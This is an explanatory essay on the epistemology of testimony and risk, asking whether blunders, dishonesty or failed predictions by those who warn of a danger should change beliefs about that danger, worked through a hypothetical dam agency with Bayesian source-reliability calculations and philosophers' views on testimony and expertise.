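# Should blunders by people who warn of a risk change beliefs about the risk?

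## The question and the routes from a blunder to a belief

People and institutions that warn of a danger sometimes steal, mismanage, exaggerate or predict wrongly, and others then ask whether the danger is real. Whether such failures should change beliefs about the danger is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. The question has come up in disputes over tobacco, climate change, nuclear power and artificial intelligence, often during scandals, when people on all sides tend to confuse several different inferences. A hypothetical case makes these inferences easier to separate.

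### The dam agency

A public agency inspects dams and forecasts floods in a river valley. It announces that a large dam above a town may fail. By its estimate the chance of a breach within twenty years is one in ten, and a breach would put the town under water. Some months later the agency gets into trouble, and the trouble could take any of these forms:

- its treasurer embezzles from it;
- its last flood forecast proves wrong;
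- a gate that it keeps for testing, built to the same design as the gates on the dam, jams open and floods a farmer's field.

The embezzlement bears on honesty and the wrong forecast on competence, but neither is evidence about the dam itself. The embezzlement is indirectly relevant, because the treasurer did not write the report on the dam. It counts against the warning only to the extent that it reveals something about the people who did, for instance that their superiors let false figures pass. The wrong forecast is fairly directly relevant, since forecasting a flood and judging a dam both require estimating how much water will come down the river.

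People react differently to dishonesty and poor performance. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reviews earlier psychological research on how observers judge character from single acts. Observers assume that an honest person will not act dishonestly in any situation, so they take one dishonest act, such as embezzling, as a reliable sign of low integrity. They also assume that a skilled person can have a bad day, so they tend to discount one poor performance, such as a strikeout by a good hitter. This research describes how people judge, not necessarily how they should. A valley resident who judged this way would hold the theft against the agency and forgive the forecast, even though the forecast is closer to the work behind the warning.

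The jammed gate is different because it is evidence about dams. The Bureau of Reclamation, which manages many of the large dams in the western United States, trains engineers to expect this kind of problem. Its *Operational Related Risks* (2019) lists operator error and gate malfunction among the ways that running a dam can lead to its failure, and describes such operational problems as frequent. A companion chapter, *Failure of Radial Tainter Gates Under Normal Operational Conditions*, covers gates that swing about a horizontal axis, and lists routine exercising during an inspection among the conditions under which one may fail. So a jam during a test is a small instance of a known hazard. How much it shows about the dam above the town depends on how similar the two gates are and whether the same crew looks after both.

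The question "Should we update?" therefore has no single answer, even for one blunder. The jam suggests that the agency maintains its equipment badly, which is a reason to rely less on its engineers. But it is also a reason to worry more about the dam, because it suggests that gates of this design stick.

### Claims, messengers and kinds of failure

A risk claim is a statement that some harm is possible, with a stated or implied probability and size. Kasperson et al. (1988) note that technical analysts usually define risk by multiplying probability by size, which assumes that society should be indifferent between a likely small loss and an unlikely large one with the same expected value. The agency's claim includes both a probability, one in ten, and a size, a drowned town.

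The messenger is the person or institution that makes the claim, here the agency. It can give the valley's residents two kinds of reason to believe the claim, testimony and argument. Testimony is someone's say-so, offered as a reason to believe what they say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* defines it as happening whenever one person tells something to another, so it isn't limited to courtrooms. An argument consists of premises and reasoning that a listener could in principle check without relying on the speaker. "Our engineers consider the dam unsafe" is testimony. A published calculation that compares the spillway's capacity with the largest flood on record is an argument, though few residents will measure the spillway themselves, and for them part of the argument still rests on the agency's word.

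A blunder is any failure by a messenger, including errors, mismanagement and wrongdoing. An error is a mistaken result reached in good faith, as the forecasters' may have been. Mismanagement is a failure to run things with proper care, such as not greasing the gate or not checking the treasurer's accounts. Wrongdoing is a breach of honesty or duty by someone who knew what they were doing or did not care.

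American regulators draw a similar line for research. The Department of Health and Human Services revised its rules in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and institutions have had to comply since January 1, 2026. The rules cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism in work that the Public Health Service supports, but not "honest error or differences of opinion", as quoted in the newsletter Report on Research Compliance (2024). They separate misconduct from mismanagement less clearly. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, a researcher acts recklessly by proceeding "with indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and the firm expects this definition to apply to supervisors as well. A director who had heard rumors about the treasurer and ignored them would be in much the same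 position.

These categories serve to assign blame, but how much blame someone deserves is a poor guide to what we should believe. If a forecaster makes honest errors every spring, people in the valley should stop relying on the forecasts, even though the forecaster deserves no punishment.

### Measuring a change of belief

Evidence usually moves a belief by some amount without settling the matter, and probability theory supplies a way to work out the amount. The prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before taking in a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio says how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them, most simply in terms of odds, where a probability of 10 percent becomes odds of 1 to 9. In the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives:

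posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose a resident who has heard nothing from the agency thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the dam is weak. The resident also thinks the agency would issue a warning with probability 0.8 if the dam were weak and 0.1 if it were sound. The likelihood ratio of a warning is then 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8. A warning therefore raises the resident's odds that the dam is weak from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a probability of about 47 percent.

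The theft and the wrong forecast change the 8 in this calculation. If the resident decides that the agency's warnings are worth a ratio of only 2, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. That is much lower than 47 percent but still above the resident's initial 10 percent. A warning with a ratio of 1, equally probable whether the dam was weak or sound, would leave the belief at 10 percent. How far the ratio should fall depends on source reliability, which is how closely the agency's statements still follow the truth. The belief would fall below 10 percent only if the agency were more likely to warn about a sound dam than a weak one, and a treasurer's embezzlement is hardly a reason to think that.

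Suppose the test gate is twice as likely to jam if the dam is weak as if it is sound, a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the odds of 8 to 9 by 2 gives 16 to 9, or 64 percent. But the jam also reflects badly on the agency's upkeep, so the resident might cut the original warning's likelihood ratio from 8 to 4. The combined ratio is then 4 times 2, or 8 again. The two effects cancel, and the resident is back at 47 percent.

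*Bayes' rule*, an explanatory article on the forum LessWrong, cautions that pieces of evidence may not be independent of one another once we assume the claim is true or assume it is false. If the agency issued its warning because inspectors had found a fault in the gate design, and the same fault caused the jam, a resident who multiplies the full ratios counts the fault twice.

### Three answers

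People who argue about cases like this tend to give one of three answers.

Some hold that a blunder is irrelevant to the truth of the claim. The best reason is that the dam is as strong or as weak after the treasurer's theft as it was the day before. Logic textbooks have long taught a version of this point about ad hominem arguments, which answer a claim by citing a fact about the person who makes it. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher David Hitchcock describes the usual treatment, which he rejects, as calling these arguments fallacious because personal failings have no bearing on the merits of a position. The related genetic fallacy is trying to discredit a claim by its origin. Under the definition in LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, the origin has to be irrelevant to the claim, a condition that people who make the accusation often drop. The treasurer's theft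 is irrelevant to a resident who can follow the spillway calculation and check its inputs, but the claim's origin is most of the evidence available to a resident who has only the agency's word.

That second resident has a reason to answer differently and discount the claim. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume traced our confidence in what others tell us to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". On his view, a listener reasons roughly like this: the agency says the dam is weak; it has generally been right about such things; so it is probably right now. The blunder weakens the middle step. Not every philosopher accepts Hume's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts reductionists, who think that a hearer needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable, with non-reductionists, who think that a hearer may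 believe a speaker by default. The case for discounting doesn't depend on which side is right, because both agree that a hearer should not believe something on a speaker's word when there is an undefeated "defeater", meaning unanswered information that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. A newcomer to the valley who knows nothing about the agency may believe it at once on the non-reductionist view, but must look into its record first on the reductionist one. On either view, the newcomer could not take the agency's word given proof that its engineers had invented their measurements.

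A blunder can also be a reason to fear the danger more. The case for this is strongest when the people who warn of a hazard also handle it. If the specialists who know most about gates cannot keep a test gate from jamming, other operators, who know less and fear the consequences less, are unlikely to do better. This reasoning does not apply to the flood forecast, and it would apply to the embezzlement only if the missing money had been meant for repairs to the dam.

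All three answers are right about something, and each goes wrong when people stretch it over blunders that it does not fit.

### The routes

A blunder by a messenger can reach a belief about a risk in several ways:

- The messenger's word may be worth less, because the messenger has turned out to be less honest or less competent than listeners supposed.
- Doubt may spread to those parts of an argument that listeners had accepted on trust, such as measurements that nobody else has made, while the other parts stand.
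- The blunder may expose a motive for issuing the warning whether or not it is true, which is the suspicion that Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, raises about AI companies.
- A failed prediction adds an entry to the messenger's track record, and its weight depends on the rest of the record and on how many false alarms even a good forecaster would raise.
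- Other people who give the same warning may lose credibility too, if they share data, methods or funding with the messenger who failed, whereas independent sources should lose little or none.
- What went wrong may be a sample of the danger itself, as with the gate.

One event can affect a belief about the risk by several of these routes at once, and some can strengthen the belief while others weaken it, as the resident's arithmetic showed.

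### Belief, trust and support for a policy

A scandal at the agency can change not only the resident's belief about the dam but also the resident's trust in the agency to manage the danger. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth defined social trust in 2000 as the willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions and actions in the management of technology, the environment, medicine and other matters of public health and safety. The terminology database of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes this definition. After the gate jams, a resident might naturally lose all such trust and still be sure that the dam is weak.

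Trust can also recover for reasons unrelated to the hazard. In two experiments, Kim and colleagues compared apology with denial as responses to an accusation. Apologizing repaired trust better when the accusation concerned competence, but denying repaired it better when the accusation concerned integrity. A well-judged apology for the flood forecast might therefore restore much of the valley residents' confidence in the agency without giving them any new information about the spillway.

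Support for the messenger's policy is also separate from belief in the warning. Suppose the agency wants to drain the reservoir, which would leave the town without its water supply. A resident who fully accepts the warning may prefer to widen the spillway, while one who puts the danger at a tenth of the agency's figure may still want the reservoir drained, because the town can find other water but cannot survive a breach. Kasperson et al. point to research in which the public's response depended not only on probability and damage but also on whether people had taken on the risk voluntarily, how familiar it was and whether they could influence it. The embezzlement is very weak evidence about the dam, but it may matter a great deal to residents' support for the policy, since it is an excellent reason not to let the agency hold the repair fund without an outside auditor.

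Survey answers can easily mix belief with trust, which makes it hard to tell how one affects the other. *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist 2021), a literature review, concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of respondents, and that most of the studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause. If a poll found that residents who distrust the agency also worry less about the dam, the scandal might have made them complacent, or they might have thought the dam was safe all along and distrusted the agency for saying it wasn't.

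## How much a source's word is worth after a blunder

The valley's residents have to rely mostly on what they are told. Philosophers disagree about why being told something gives anyone a reason to believe it, and their answers affect what they think is lost when a source blunders.

### Why say-so is evidence

Hume argues in *Of Miracles* that we trust witnesses because of experience, just as we expect better weather in June than in December. He weighs the cases on one side against those on the other, so a hundred against fifty leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one leave us fairly confident. By this count, one wrong flood forecast after many good ones should only slightly reduce our trust in the agency. Hume is much harsher about bad character, writing that a person "noted for falsehood and villany" has no authority with us at all.

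Hume's Scottish contemporary Thomas Reid observed that even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. Reid thought that people naturally tend to speak the truth and believe what they hear. On this non-reductionist view, we may believe a speaker by default, much as we believe our eyes. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady defended a similar view in *Testimony* (1992). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of his argument is that nobody could meet Hume's demand. To check whether Alice tells the truth, I may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill I may have to ask Carly, until I run out of new people and come back to Alice.

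Fricker (1994) takes a position between these two in *Against Gullibility*. She rejects a general right to believe whatever one hears, which she thinks would license gullibility. She agrees with Coady that nobody could show that testimony as a whole is reliable without relying on testimony, but she thinks a listener only has to establish that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement. The listener can often do so from the subject matter and the speaker's record, character and circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she later exempted young children from this requirement because they have not yet seen enough of the world to have such reasons.

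On all three views, a blunder typically works as an undercutting defeater: it removes the support a reason gave without being evidence for the opposite. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an optometrist warns a patient that eye drops will make her vision unreliable for a few hours, and on the way home she seems to see a puppy in a field. The warning takes away her reason for thinking there is a puppy in the field, but it isn't evidence that the field is empty. Similarly, proof that the agency's engineers had invented their measurements would not show that the dam was sound. To conclude that it was sound, residents would need something like a survey in which other engineers had found no fault.

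The views differ over how the defeater works. For Hume, the blunder is one more case to weigh, and trust falls by degrees. For Reid and Coady, it can cancel the default trust, and the listener then needs positive reasons to believe the agency. Fricker separates facts that show a speaker is untrustworthy from facts that only raise the question, which call for some investigation before belief. The treasurer's embezzlement is of the second kind, and the obvious thing to investigate is whether the treasurer's superiors also oversaw the report on the dam.

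On all three views, then, listeners should look for evidence about an agency once it is in trouble. Critics of Fricker cite psychological research suggesting that people are bad at telling when a speaker's statement is false. This is less of a problem after an institutional scandal, because residents can read the audit instead of judging anyone's sincerity from their manner.

### A model of a doubtful source

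The idea of a defeater leaves open how much support a blunder removes. *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, offers a simple way to calculate this. In their model, a source is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener assigns probability *r* to its being reliable. A reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one warns with a fixed probability, *a*, whether or not the danger is real.

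If the dam is weak, a warning can come about in two ways. The agency may be reliable, which has probability r, or it may be unreliable and happen to warn, which has probability (1 − r)a. If the dam is sound, only an unreliable agency would warn. Dividing the probability of a warning in the one case by its probability in the other gives:

likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

Suppose a resident starts out 10 percent sure that the dam is weak, and a is 0.5. If the resident is 80 percent sure that the agency is reliable (r = 0.8), the top of the fraction is 0.8 + 0.1 and the bottom is 0.1, so the ratio is 9. Odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9, or 50 percent. If a scandal cuts r to 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.7 divided by 0.3, or about 2.3, and the resident's belief that the dam is weak falls to about 21 percent. If r drops to zero, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 10 percent. The table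 gives more values and also shows what the resident should believe if the agency had instead declared the dam safe.

| r | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Belief that the dam is weak after a warning | Belief that the dam is weak after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 21% | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 14% | 6.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

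The most important number is in the bottom row, where the warning is worthless and listeners again return to their prior, but go no lower. The scandal alone gives residents no reason to conclude that the dam is safe.

Someone who loses trust in a source should also give its reassurances less weight. Before the scandal, an all-clear would have lowered the resident's belief to about 1 percent, but with r at 0.4 the belief falls only to 4.5 percent. The resident would be inconsistent to dismiss the agency's warnings because of the scandal but still take comfort when it calls another dam safe.

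The losses are largest at the top of the table, where a drop in r from 0.9 to 0.8 takes 18 percentage points off the belief. A drop from 0.2 to zero takes off only 4. The same blunder should therefore change people's beliefs more when it comes from a messenger they highly trusted than from one they already trusted little.

The probability a matters too. Suppose the blunder shows that the agency almost always warns when careless, so that a is 0.9 instead of 0.5. With r still at 0.8, the resident's belief drops from 50 percent to 38 percent. An agency with an r of only 0.4 that rarely warns when careless, with a at 0.1, would still bring the resident's belief to 46 percent.

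In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a warning can never be a reason to feel safer, because an unreliable source has no connection with the truth. A model by the philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allows for sources so bad that their warnings are reassuring. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, call such a source anti-reliable, and give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise of one car leads a buyer to prefer another. The dam agency could become anti-reliable if it hid the faults in its own dams and invented faults in a rival's. If it warned about 60 percent of sound dams and 30 percent of weak ones, the likelihood ratio would be one half, and a warning would lower the resident's belief to about 5 percent. Carelessness alone is very unlikely to produce this pattern, because a source can hardly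 be wrong more often than chance unless something links its statements to the truth.

It can be hard to say what the prior was. A resident's initial 10 percent may itself come from the agency's earlier bulletins, and then a scandal that discredits those bulletins also removes part of the prior. People who defer completely to experts face a similar difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Linda Zagzebski and some other philosophers hold that an authority's testimony replaces the hearer's other reasons rather than adding to them. If the authority then loses its standing, the hearer presumably has to go back to those other reasons, such as having seen water seeping from the foot of the dam.

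### When the warning itself lowers trust

The resident can also use the warning to judge the agency, because a surprising warning is evidence about whoever gives it. A reliable agency would warn only if the dam were weak, which the resident thinks is 10 percent likely. An unreliable agency has a 50 percent chance of warning. The warning is thus five times as probable from an unreliable agency, so the odds that the agency is reliable change from 4:1 to 4:5. The warning alone raises the resident's belief that the dam is weak from 10 percent to 50 percent and lowers trust in the agency from 80 percent to 44 percent, before the agency has done anything wrong.

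Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, derive the general rule that a warning lowers trust in its source when the listener's prior for the danger is below *a* and raises it when the prior is above *a*. People who warn of improbable disasters therefore start with less trust, for reasons unrelated to their conduct, but they can regain it if the danger proves real. If other engineers later confirmed that the dam was weak, the resident's trust in the agency would rise to 89 percent.

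This two-way updating makes it easy to count a story's improbability twice. According to Hume, the Romans had a saying that they would not believe a certain kind of story even if Cato, who was famous for his honesty, told it. Such a listener weighs Cato's honesty against the improbability of the story. It would be a mistake to trust Cato less because the story is improbable, and then to weigh that reduced trust against the same improbability. For this reason, Fricker advises using the estimate of a speaker's trustworthiness from before the incredible statement. In the dam case, the correct answer of 50 percent uses the original trust of 80 percent. A resident who first cut trust to 44 percent because the warning sounded wild, and then applied the formula, would get only 22 percent.

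Experiments suggest that people update in both directions. Collins and colleagues gave 99 volunteers, mostly recruited through Lund University mailing lists, short texts on six topics. In one, volunteers read a claim about the best remedy for a severe cough and rated from 0 to 10 how convincing they found it. For some the remedy was expected (plenty to drink), and for others it was unexpected (valium). They then imagined hearing the same claim from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, and rated it again. An earlier conference paper of the same title (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) lists the other pairs of sources, which include a retired meteorologist and a five-year-old with a toy weather station.

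Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable sources lowered them by 0.72. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the rise was 2.23 points and the fall was 1.73. They interpret the falls as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable. Another possible explanation is that the participants, who first saw the claim as a bare sentence in a survey, assumed that it came from somebody sensible. Learning that a drug addict had said it would then have removed only an unwarranted increase in their belief, returning them to their prior rather than below it.

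Two further experiments tested whether the content of a claim changes trust in its source. Participants rated a source's reliability before and after learning what the source had said. Among 131 people from the university sample, expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 online workers, expected claims raised the ratings by 0.51, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. A final experiment with 416 people avoided any mention of reliability. Participants read that a source had made an expected or an unexpected claim to somebody else, and then rated a new, neutral claim from the same source. They found the new claim 0.64 points less convincing if the first had been unexpected, even though nobody had shown that the first claim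 was false. The effect is modest and comes from ratings of convincingness in invented situations, but it is in the direction the models predict.

By the same process, a single warning can raise one listener's trust in its source and lower another's. A resident who already put the chance of a weak dam at 70 percent would trust the agency a little more after the warning, at 85 percent, while the resident who started at 10 percent would trust it much less. In the model, however, a single warning cannot make one person more worried about the danger and another less, because the likelihood ratio is never below 1.

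Two conflicting reports can also polarize listeners over the danger. Henderson and Gebharter illustrate this with two jurors who hear the same mixed evidence but trust different witnesses. Suppose two valley residents both start at 10 percent. The agency warns that the dam is weak, and an engineer working for the dam's owner says it is sound. One resident puts the agency's reliability at 0.8 and the engineer's at 0.4, and the other does the reverse. With a at 0.5 for both sources, the first ends up at 30 percent and the second at about 3 percent, though both have updated correctly. A scandal that one took seriously and the other dismissed as a smear could easily create such a difference in trust.

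How often this happens outside the model is uncertain. Henderson and Gebharter concede that the model does not convincingly explain the best-known experiment on the subject, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies and moved further apart. The participants had no reason beforehand to trust one study more than the other. The model fits better where people already have settled views about their sources, as viewers of rival news channels do.

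### Which failures are relevant

r combines competence with honesty, because the agency reports the truth only if its engineers judge the dam correctly and its managers publish what the engineers found. If these are independent, r is roughly one probability multiplied by the other. An agency that scores 0.9 on each has an r of about 0.8. If bad forecasts lowered its competence score to 0.5, r would fall to 0.45. Learning that its managers published honestly only half the time would have the same effect.

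Incompetence and dishonesty can still have different consequences, because they affect what the agency does when it is not reporting the truth. Confused engineers may err in either direction, so a might stay near 0.5. With r at 0.45, a warning from them would bring the resident's estimate to 23 percent. Managers who wanted a bigger repair budget would always warn, which would put a at 1 and the estimate at 17 percent. If the agency had to pay for repairs out of its own funds, dishonest managers would keep quiet about faults. With a at 0.05 and r still at 0.45, a warning from them would bring the estimate to 66 percent. Listeners who learn that a messenger is dishonest therefore also need to know which false statements the messenger would gain from making.

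Trust also varies by subject. Fricker observes that we can reasonably believe a notoriously inaccurate person about what they had for breakfast, and that a generally trustworthy person may be unreliable about a notoriously difficult subject or one they are emotionally involved in. She doubts that there are useful generalizations about the reliability of testimony as a whole, and expects any that exist to concern particular subjects or types of speaker. This suggests asking whether the cause of a blunder would also have affected the warning.

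How much an institution's word is worth after a blunder depends partly on who produced the statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a United Nations Population Commission report that combined the work of many members. It contained claims that no single member believed, or had evidence for, until the report came out. How reliable such a claim is depends on the people who measured, compiled and checked it, and on their procedures. The dam report is probably a statement of this kind. The treasurer's theft could be a reason to doubt it if the finance office and the dam inspectors share a weakness, such as a director who does not check anyone's work.

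A rough calculation shows how much such a link could matter. Suppose the resident thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the agency has strict supervision, which would give it an r of 0.8, and a 30 percent chance that supervision is lax, which would give it an r of 0.4. The average r is 0.68, and after the warning the resident puts the chance that the dam is weak at 37 percent. If embezzlement is five times as common under lax supervision, news of the theft raises the chance of lax supervision from 30 to 68 percent and lowers the average r to 0.53. The resident's estimate that the dam is weak then falls to 26 percent, even though the theft happened in an unrelated department. The theft would not change the estimate if embezzlement were just as common under strict supervision, or if outside auditors had already examined the inspectors' work and found it sound.

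Mismanagement is often more relevant than theft to a source's reliability, because the same managers tend to set budgets, hire staff and decide how carefully people check results. An agency that loses its invoices may well lose its inspection records. But many organizations do some things well and others badly, and one with chaotic accounts can have excellent engineers. Given the research that Kim and colleagues reviewed, people are likely to be too quick to judge the rest of a source's work by its dishonesty.

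### What a novice can look at

A resident who cannot judge the engineering must estimate r from outside. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which concerns a novice faced with two experts who disagree. He described five kinds of evidence that a novice could use. For the dam, with the agency on one side and the owner's engineer on the other, they would be:

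- **The arguments that each side gives.** Most residents could not check the spillway calculation, but they could notice whether the agency answered the engineer's objections or avoided them.
- **Agreement from other experts.** Support from engineers elsewhere would help, provided that they had not simply repeated the agency's view.
- **Appraisals by people who can judge the experts, including credentials.** The inspectors' licenses and any outside review of their department would count here.
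- **Interests and biases.** Residents could ask whether the agency would gain funds from a repair program, and what the owner would lose by closing the dam.
- **Track records.** A novice who cannot follow a forecast can still see whether the field flooded, and can compare the agency's past forecasts with what happened.

Of the three blunders, the wrong forecast bears most clearly on this evidence, because it is part of the agency's track record. The jammed gate might lead outside reviewers to criticize the agency's maintenance. The embezzlement is hardly relevant unless it shows that the agency's staff had a financial interest in the warning. Goldman considered track records potentially the best of the five kinds of evidence, because they let a novice verify expertise without having it. They are less useful for rare disasters, since the agency may never have predicted a dam failure before.

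Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), proposed criteria for judging scientific testimony that she thought ordinary citizens could apply with a web search. The criteria are expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility, followed by whether the trustworthy experts agree. Expertise ranges from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active and leading researchers in the field itself, so a hydrologist who had published on dam failure would outrank an agency director who had trained as an accountant. Her signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, plagiarism, faked data, selective quotation and misrepresentation of opponents. Epistemic responsibility means being answerable to others who can judge the evidence. Experts fail this test when they avoid peer review or keep repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding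 to the refutation.

By Anderson's criteria, inventing measurements would damage the warning's credibility far more than stealing money would, because her signs of dishonesty mostly concern how people treat evidence. A single wrong forecast made in good faith would not count against the agency's honesty or responsibility, but its response to the error might. If its forecasters published their error, explained it and let outsiders examine the method, residents would have some reason to rely on them again. If they kept using the method after other hydrologists had shown what was wrong with it, residents would have good reason to doubt the dam report too, especially if the report took its estimate of the largest possible flood from the same forecasters.

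## When an argument can be judged without trusting its author

Goldman and Anderson wrote for people who cannot judge an expert's reasoning themselves. A resident who can follow the agency's spillway calculation can check it instead. If the calculation is correct, it may hardly matter who wrote it or what else they have done.

### Argument and authority

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, claimed that argument screens off authority. A screens off B from C when learning B no longer changes the probability of C once we know A.

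Yudkowsky imagines a listener, Arthur, who hears two surprising statements about rocks, both given without reasons. One comes from Barry, a famous geologist, and the other from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has psychotic episodes. Arthur thinks Barry's statement is 90 percent likely to be true and Charles's 10 percent. He also hears two surprising statements about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie's argument needs several leaps of faith. Arthur gives David's statement 90 percent and Ernie's 10 percent.

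So far a good reputation and a good argument seem to count equally. Suppose Arthur then asks Barry and Charles for their technical cases, and David and Ernie for their credentials. If Barry's and Charles's cases are equally good and the references check out, Barry keeps at most a minor advantage over Charles. But David keeps his full advantage over Ernie even if their credentials turn out to be the same.

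To explain this, Yudkowsky drew a causal chain from truth to argument to expert opinion. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and their existence is a sign that the claim is true. Someone who already has the arguments does not need the sign:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

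In words, the claim is just as probable given the argument and the expert's opinion as it is given the argument alone.

Replying to a reader, Yudkowsky added that noise and bias also influence what experts believe. A blunder suggests that they have influenced the agency, which makes its opinions a poorer sign that good arguments exist. But the blunder doesn't weaken an argument that a resident has already checked.

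Suppose that a correct calculation showing the spillway to be too small exists for 80 percent of weak dams and 5 percent of sound ones. The agency issues warnings for 90 percent of the dams with such a calculation and 10 percent of those without one. A resident who initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the dam is weak should raise that to 37 percent after hearing only the warning. A resident who has checked the calculation should raise it to 64 percent, whether or not the agency has also issued a warning. Now suppose a blunder shows that the agency is careless and issues warnings for half of the dams without such a calculation. The estimate based only on the warning should fall to 15 percent, while the estimate based on the calculation should stay at 64 percent.

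Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can stop relying on authority completely, because a good expert is more likely to know about any opposing evidence, and judging a single step of an argument may take thirty years of experience. He would give a statement about probability slightly more credence from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes's authority.

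### Does authority screen off argument?

One reader objected that nothing in Yudkowsky's essay supported the asymmetry. The reader thought the same words could be rearranged to argue equally well that authority screens off evidence. Yudkowsky replied that the order of the chain depends on what can cause what. Giving a theory's supporters more prestige would not make the theory true or improve the arguments for it, although it might make those arguments look better.

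This seems right about causes, but screening off also requires the argument to be the only link between the truth and the expert's opinion, and often it isn't. Another reader pointed out that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. An inspector who has walked a hundred dams may dislike the look of this one without being able to say why in a report. That unease is still evidence, even for a resident who has checked every line of the report. A blunder showing that the inspector has poor judgment should therefore make this resident somewhat less confident that the dam is dangerous, though it should affect a neighbor who has only the inspector's word more.

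Some philosophers hold views that seem to need the opposite thesis, that judgments make evidence redundant. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, traces several recent theories to this thesis and argues that it is false. He asks what people should make of their own judgments. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis has the test results, and also knows that a competent doctor has reached this diagnosis, which any colleague would treat as evidence. Counting both the results and the diagnosis as evidence looks like counting the results twice. The doctor could avoid this by letting the diagnosis replace the results, or by treating the diagnosis as redundant given the results. The second option would be the counterpart of Yudkowsky's claim.

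In one of Weatherson's counterexamples, a doctor called Helen is twelve hours into a shift, when doctors are usually too cautious. Helen knows this, but she doesn't know that she is an exception. She thinks a patient probably needs a certain drug, but it could do harm if she is wrong, so doctors would normally run more tests first. If her judgment replaced the medical evidence, she would have only a hesitant opinion from a doctor who is probably too hesitant, and she should therefore correct for the hesitation and give the drug at once. Weatherson considers that "a horrible breach of good medical practice", because she still has good evidence that the drug might be harmful.

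He also finds a regress. If a judgment replaces the evidence behind it, a second judgment about the first should replace the first, and so on until the doctor has no evidence left.

If Weatherson is right, a resident who has checked the spillway figures can keep relying on the figures themselves, and not only on the fact that someone of the resident's ability found them convincing. But his arguments do not establish Yudkowsky's claim, because evidence and judgment might both count.

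### Premises taken on trust

Most arguments are harder to check than algebra. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) observes in *Epistemic Dependence* that he believes smoking causes lung cancer without having any of the evidence himself. In his formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something. He thinks such a belief can be rational, and that laypeople who insist on working everything out for themselves will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

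Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of light produced a certain kind of short-lived particle. According to William Bugg, one of the 99, building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 of the events they were looking for. Hardwig notes that many people who sign such a paper will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

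Hardwig also argues that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert on personal grounds, such as lying, bias or covering for colleagues. He thinks these grounds matter less among peers, who can test one another's arguments, so that cheats "will be found out". But his own example suggests a limit to this, because a physicist who had faked some of the photographs would undermine the result for every reader, including those who could follow all of the mathematics. Hardwig says that news of a fraud horrifies researchers partly because it forces them to acknowledge how much of their own work rests on results they could not verify.

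To someone who has read and understood an argument, a blunder therefore matters only if it affects premises they took on trust. Faking photographs would affect them, but cheating on a tax return probably would not.

Psychologists have tested whether people combine arguments and sources in roughly this way. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, used Bayesian probability to predict that the content of an argument and the reliability of its source multiply rather than add, and two experiments supported the prediction. Better statistics therefore raise belief a great deal when they come from an honest speaker and hardly at all when they come from a liar. If content and reliability added, better statistics would raise belief by the same amount in both cases.

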